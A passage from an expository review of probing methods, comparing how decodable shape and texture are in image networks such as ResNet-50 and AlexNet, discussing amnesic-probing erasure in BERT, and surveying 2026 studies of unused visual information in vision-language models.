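Comparisons within one network avoid this problem, but they give mixed results. Removing 300 texture neurons lowered the stylized network's mask score more than removing 300 shape neurons did, while in the ImageNet network removing the shape neurons lowered it more. Both results count against the paper's interpretation. The category scores fit it better, but the differences between removing shape and texture neurons are only 2.1 points for the stylized network and 0.4 for the ImageNet network.

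### Readouts from other shape-biased networks

No published study appears to have repeated the original sixteen-way shape and texture readouts on networks trained on Stylized ImageNet. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* still cites only two papers for shape information in intermediate layers, one by Hermann and colleagues and one by Islam and colleagues. Singer and colleagues fit linear classifiers to the layers of VGG-16, but to separate manmade objects from natural ones, which doesn't isolate shape from texture.

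Without that experiment, we don't know whether stylized training makes shape more linearly decodable, texture less so, or both. Other comparisons of inner layers suggest that some of the network's organisation stays the same. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* examined how networks represent animals, ordinary objects and objects that resemble animals. Training on Stylized ImageNet did not make a network group the animal-like objects with animals. Its representation correlated at 0.52 with a model that groups them with other objects, and at only 0.07 with one that groups them with animals. A network that organised images mainly by overall shape might have grouped them with animals instead.

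Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, come closer to a direct test of decodability, although their shape-biased network did not train on stylized images. It is a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, whose convolutional filters sample more widely spaced positions. They froze this network and a standard one, both trained on ImageNet, and fitted a new last layer to each for several small image collections:

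| Images | Standard network | Shape-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes, 70 classes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Sketches, 100 classes | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

Here each readout was trained and tested on the same kind of image, so unfamiliar images can't explain the scores. The standard network was only two or three points behind the shape-biased network on silhouettes and sketches, which suggests that most of the shape information needed for these tasks was already linearly decodable. Some of it may be decodable without learned features, but the paper reports no readout from raw pixels or an untrained network to test this. The shape-biased network lost 26.5 points on dog breeds, much more than it gained, probably because breeds often differ in fine details of fur and markings.

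## What decodability does and does not show about learned features

A researcher may draw four separate conclusions when a shape readout scores well: the layer contains information about shape, this information is linearly accessible, training put it there, and the network uses it to classify images. The shape studies give good evidence that the information is present and linearly accessible, but much less evidence that training put it there or that the network uses it.

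### Presence and linear access

Shape information is present in a layer if any classifier, linear or not, can use that layer to identify shape better than chance on new images. The readouts from AlexNet's pool3 and ResNet-50's pre-pool layer scored 77.9% and 66.2%, well above the 6.25% expected by chance. These scores alone aren't very informative, because the input image also contains the shape, and a layer could lack the information only if earlier processing had destroyed it. The readouts may have relied on local contours or on recognising familiar photographs, so it is less clear what the information consists of.

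Because the readouts were linear, they also show that shape is linearly accessible, at least for images like these. How accessible it is depends on the comparison. Belinkov recommends using baselines and also upper bounds, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained for the same task. By the human standard, AlexNet's readout has little room to improve, because people in the survey by Kim and colleagues named 78% of the shapes. But those people hadn't studied hundreds of labelled images made from the same photographs. Belinkov thinks readouts support relative claims, such as how extractable a property is, better than absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

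Comparing two properties is harder still. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fitted readouts to the speech model wav2vec2 and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that these figures don't show which property contributes more to the activations. They instead predict the activations from all the properties together, then leave one property out and measure how much less of the variance the others explain. This would put shape and texture in AlexNet on a common scale, which accuracies of 77.9% and 65.6% do not. It would still not show what the network does with the activations.

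### What training added

To show that training put the shape information in the features, a researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one. Belinkov cites several language studies in which readouts recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights. For the cue-conflict images, Hermann and colleagues report chance level but no untrained baseline. Training would have added about 8 points if an untrained AlexNet scored 70% on the same images, and about 58 points if it scored 20%. The published results are compatible with either. The comparison would require only a network with random weights and the same images, splits and readouts.

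Islam and colleagues' segmentation readouts did much better on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 than on an untrained one, so training makes an object's region and category easier to extract. But Hermann and Lampinen decoded letter shapes from an untrained AlexNet, so the architecture alone can contribute a good deal to decodability.

Even a large gain over an untrained network wouldn't show that the task required shape. Belinkov and two colleagues trained language models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Readouts could still learn to predict it from the trained models. Similarly, training on texture could make some contours easier to decode as a by-product, because a filter that learns to detect the boundaries between strands of fur may also respond to the boundary of the animal.

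### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers fit the readout after the network has been trained, and for a different task. Belinkov's main criticism is that the analysis leaves out the network's original task. High readout accuracy shows that the activations are correlated with the decoded property, but to learn whether the network relies on that property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

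In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the final activations of BERT, an early transformer language model. They then removed the directions that the classifier relied on, fitted a new classifier to the remainder, and repeated this until a classifier could do almost no better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

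Any edit might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly:

| Property | Readout accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
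| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT and found no detectable correlation between how accurately a property could be read out and how important it was to the model, although six is a small sample. The readout for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. The readout for named entities (such as people and places) was only 7 points more accurate than guessing the most common label, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points.

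The result for phrases applies only to the final layer and to words that BERT could see. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it does in training, removing the phrase information lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in later layers, where it no longer needs them.

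Belinkov also cites a case in which a model evidently did use the information decoded from it. When Giulianelli and colleagues used a readout of grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, the model did better on tests of subject-verb agreement.

### Does a linear readout show what the next layer uses?

The main defence of linear readouts is that they resemble the computation in the network's next layer. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who warn that a more complex classifier may infer features that the network doesn't use. In networks like AlexNet and ResNet-50, a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so if a linear readout can extract shape, the next layer can too.

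This shows only that the next layer could extract shape. Whether it does depends on its weights. If the post-pool activations of ResNet-50 change by a small amount $\delta$, the 1,000 scores change by

$$\Delta z = W\delta$$

where $W$ contains the weights of the last layer. With fewer scores than activations, at least 1,048 independent directions satisfy $W\delta = 0$. A readout could in principle identify every shape from those directions alone, and the network's scores would contain none of that information.

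A real readout probably relies on some directions that the last layer uses and some that it doesn't. To separate them, one could split each image's activations into the part that affects the scores and the part that doesn't, then fit a shape readout to each. If only the second part supported an accurate readout, the defence would fail for that layer.

The cue-conflict test does provide some evidence of use, because it changes the shape while holding the texture category fixed. Each texture appears equally often with the fifteen other shapes. If shape had no influence on the answers, the answers that didn't match the texture would match the shape one time in fifteen, whatever categories the network favored. For the center-crop ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 28.4%, whose texture match was 41.1%, that gives

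$$\frac{100\% - 41.1\%}{15} \approx 3.9\%$$

Its actual shape match was 16.3%. For AlexNet, the same calculation gives 4.5%, compared with an actual 19.3%. Both networks therefore use shape to some extent, if "shape" includes any contour that helps identify the object. But these figures don't show whether the networks use the same directions as the readouts, or how much shape contributes to their answers on ordinary photographs.

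### What an erasure test for shape would involve

In the shape studies described here, no one erased shape from an image classifier the way Elazar and colleagues erased grammar from BERT. Islam and colleagues came closest by removing neurons, but they measured the effect on segmentation readouts, so their results don't show what the network's own classifier uses.

The post-pool layer of ResNet-50 would be a convenient place to start. A researcher would fit a sixteen-way shape readout on cue-conflict images and put its weights into a matrix $V$, adjusted so that the columns are perpendicular and have length one. The edited activations would be

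$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

Each round removes up to sixteen directions, and the researcher would continue until a new readout scored close to 6.25% on held-out images. They would then feed $h'$ to the unchanged last layer and record shape match, texture match and accuracy on ordinary photographs. As a control, they would take the same measurements after removing random directions instead. If accuracy on photographs fell much further than in the control, the network probably relied on the directions removed in the rounds.

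The choice of images matters a great deal. In the earlier example with activations $(s, 3t)$ and score $s + 9t$, a readout fitted on cue-conflict images finds the direction $(1, 0)$, which contains only shape. A readout fitted on ordinary photographs finds $(1, 3)$, because shape and texture always agree there. Erasing each direction has these effects on the scores:

| Image | Original score | $(1, 0)$ erased | $(1, 3)$ erased |
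|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat fur | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | −8 | −9 | 0 |
| Elephant shape, cat fur | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Elephant shape, elephant skin | −10 | −9 | 0 |

Erasing shape using a readout fitted on photographs destroys the classifier's performance, but this does not show that the classifier depended entirely on shape, because the erasure also removes texture. When the readout is fitted on cue-conflict images instead, erasure changes every score by one point and leaves every answer the same. Whether the network "uses" shape then depends on whether one compares scores or answers. Elazar and colleagues measured both for BERT, comparing its full probability distribution before and after each edit.

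Cue-conflict images reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a direction in ResNet-50 responds to cats in general, whether the evidence is an ear or a patch of fur. That direction would help a shape readout, so the procedure would erase it, and the network would then get worse at recognising cats by their fur. Fitting a texture readout before and after the edit would reveal some of this damage. As another check, Elazar and colleagues supplied the erased property to the model directly and retrained the output layer. If performance didn't recover, the procedure must have removed something else as well.

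Another difficulty is that with 716 training images and 2,048 activations, a readout can fit its training labels using partly accidental directions. It might take many rounds of erasure to bring held-out accuracy down, and by then the edit could have removed much that has nothing to do with shape. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase labels for grammatical relations from BERT, and its word accuracy fell to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so the extra damage from erasing the property itself was small.

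Erasure can also miss information that a network uses. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later nonlinear layers may recover the information from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, readouts from later layers recovered most of it when the words were not masked. Erasing shape at AlexNet's pool3 carries the same risk because fc6 and fc7 are nonlinear. The risk is smaller at ResNet-50's post-pool layer, where only one linear step remains, but the network may already have used shape in earlier layers, for example to identify which patches of fur belong to the animal.

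### Data, weights and the meaning of shape

Hermann and colleagues attribute the difference between people and networks mainly to the networks' training images. Distorting colors, adding blur and noise, cropping less aggressively and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%. Shape match rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the increase in bias didn't come only from fewer texture matches. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. By contrast, replacing convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, barely changed shape bias (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50).

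Kirichenko and colleagues attribute more of the problem to how the last layer weights its features, although retraining that layer on stylized images closed only about a fifth of the gap in shape bias. The two explanations are compatible, since the training data influence both the features and the weights, but they differ on how much of the problem remains once the features are fixed.

Another result from Hermann and colleagues suggests that data changes the features as well. They trained a ResNet-50 with labels but used the stronger image distortions and longer training of SimCLR, a method for learning without labels. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained a new final layer on standard ImageNet. The resulting network had a shape bias of 40.4%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network whose final layer was retrained in the same way. Since both final layers were new, the difference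 probably comes from the frozen features.

Islam and colleagues raise a different objection, that a correct label for a whole image is weak evidence of how much of the object's form a network encodes. This applies equally to the sixteen-way readout and to shape bias, since each gives only one category per image. The readout experiments are good evidence against the idea that ImageNet training leaves only texture, but they can't show whether the surviving information is shape in the sense that Islam and colleagues mean.

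### The same question in vision-language models

Researchers now ask similar questions about vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. These models turn an image into visual tokens, each a list of activations for one part of the image, and pass them to a language model. When a vision-language model gets a color or shape wrong, the visual tokens may lack the right information, or the language model may have failed to use it.

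Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each happens. They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the color, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. They counted an error as a failure to use information only if their probe found evidence in the visual tokens for both the object and its correct attribute.

For attributes, the probe passes each visual token through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. If the object is a yellow car, the probe calculates what fraction of the other color words rank below "yellow", then averages this over the tokens that cover the car. It repeats this at every layer, and a logistic regression combines the results into a yes-or-no decision. In both models the visual tokens come before the question, so the question can't influence them and any evidence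 in them must come from the image. For objects, the best probe measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the right part of the image.

By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use encoded evidence. The probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds. Let $U$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is encoded, and $n$ the share in which the probe finds none. They added noise to the object in each image and measured this share again, calling the result $n_-$ here. They assume that when evidence is truly missing, the probe reports none at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Then

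$$n \ge n_-(1 - U), \qquad \text{so} \qquad U \ge 1 - \frac{n}{n_-}$$

For LLaVA, $n$ is 15.6% and the lower bound is 77.5%, which implies $n_-$ is about 69%. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%. The upper bounds, based on blurring everything except the object, are less informative because the blur hardly changed how often the probe found evidence.

The lower bounds are valid only if the assumption holds. If a model encodes that an object is a banana but not what color this banana is, the word "yellow" may still rank highly because bananas are usually yellow. The probe would then falsely indicate evidence of this banana's color. Noise makes the banana harder to recognise, so these false positives could be rarer on noisy images than on the originals. The true share of unused evidence could then be below the lower bound.

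Shape was the hardest attribute to detect. In LLaVA, the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a true attribute above a false one, was 0.91 for shape and 0.97 for both color and material. In Qwen, it was 0.87 for shape and 0.94 for the other two. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small patch can reveal an object's color or material, while telling a round table from a square one requires the table's outer boundary. Their shape labels are words such as "round" and "curved", which are closer to an object's form than the category labels in the cue-conflict experiments.

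They also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing attention from the text to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained, and the probe presumably missed evidence for some of the corrected errors in the other group.

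Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, reports a similar gap in six vision-language models. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and selected 83 cases in which this barely changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. Linear readouts from the models' own vision encoders could still tell the blurred images from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Selecting cases where Qwen3-VL's output barely changed weakens this as evidence of unused information. So does the fact that detecting blur isn't the same as encoding what the question asked about. In some cases, the answer may also have been just as clear after blurring.

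Even a model's output scores can contain information that is irrelevant to its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. A linear readout of the models' highest scores for possible next words could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. An image classifier's scores could likewise retain information about shape.

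By contrast, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) found that disrupting decodable information did change a model's answers. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of colored shapes joined by arrows. They found the image positions where a linear readout could identify a property, such as whether a shape was a circle or a square, and replaced the activations there with an average. In the middle and late layers of the vision encoder, this reduced accuracy on shape questions by about 50 points more than replacing the same number of random positions did. For arrow direction, readouts beat chance, but the model's answers were only 53.9% correct, where guessing would give 50%. Disrupting that signal could therefore reveal very little, because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

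In early trials of the experiment, some readouts scored almost perfectly by detecting a color in one patch of the image without identifying which object the question was about. Yoshida and colleagues corrected this by adding diagrams that lacked the object in question, so that the readout had to learn to indicate when it was absent. Their intervention is less precise than erasure because it replaces everything encoded at a position, including the letter that identifies the object. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model relies on something at that position, but not necessarily on the direction the shape readout found.
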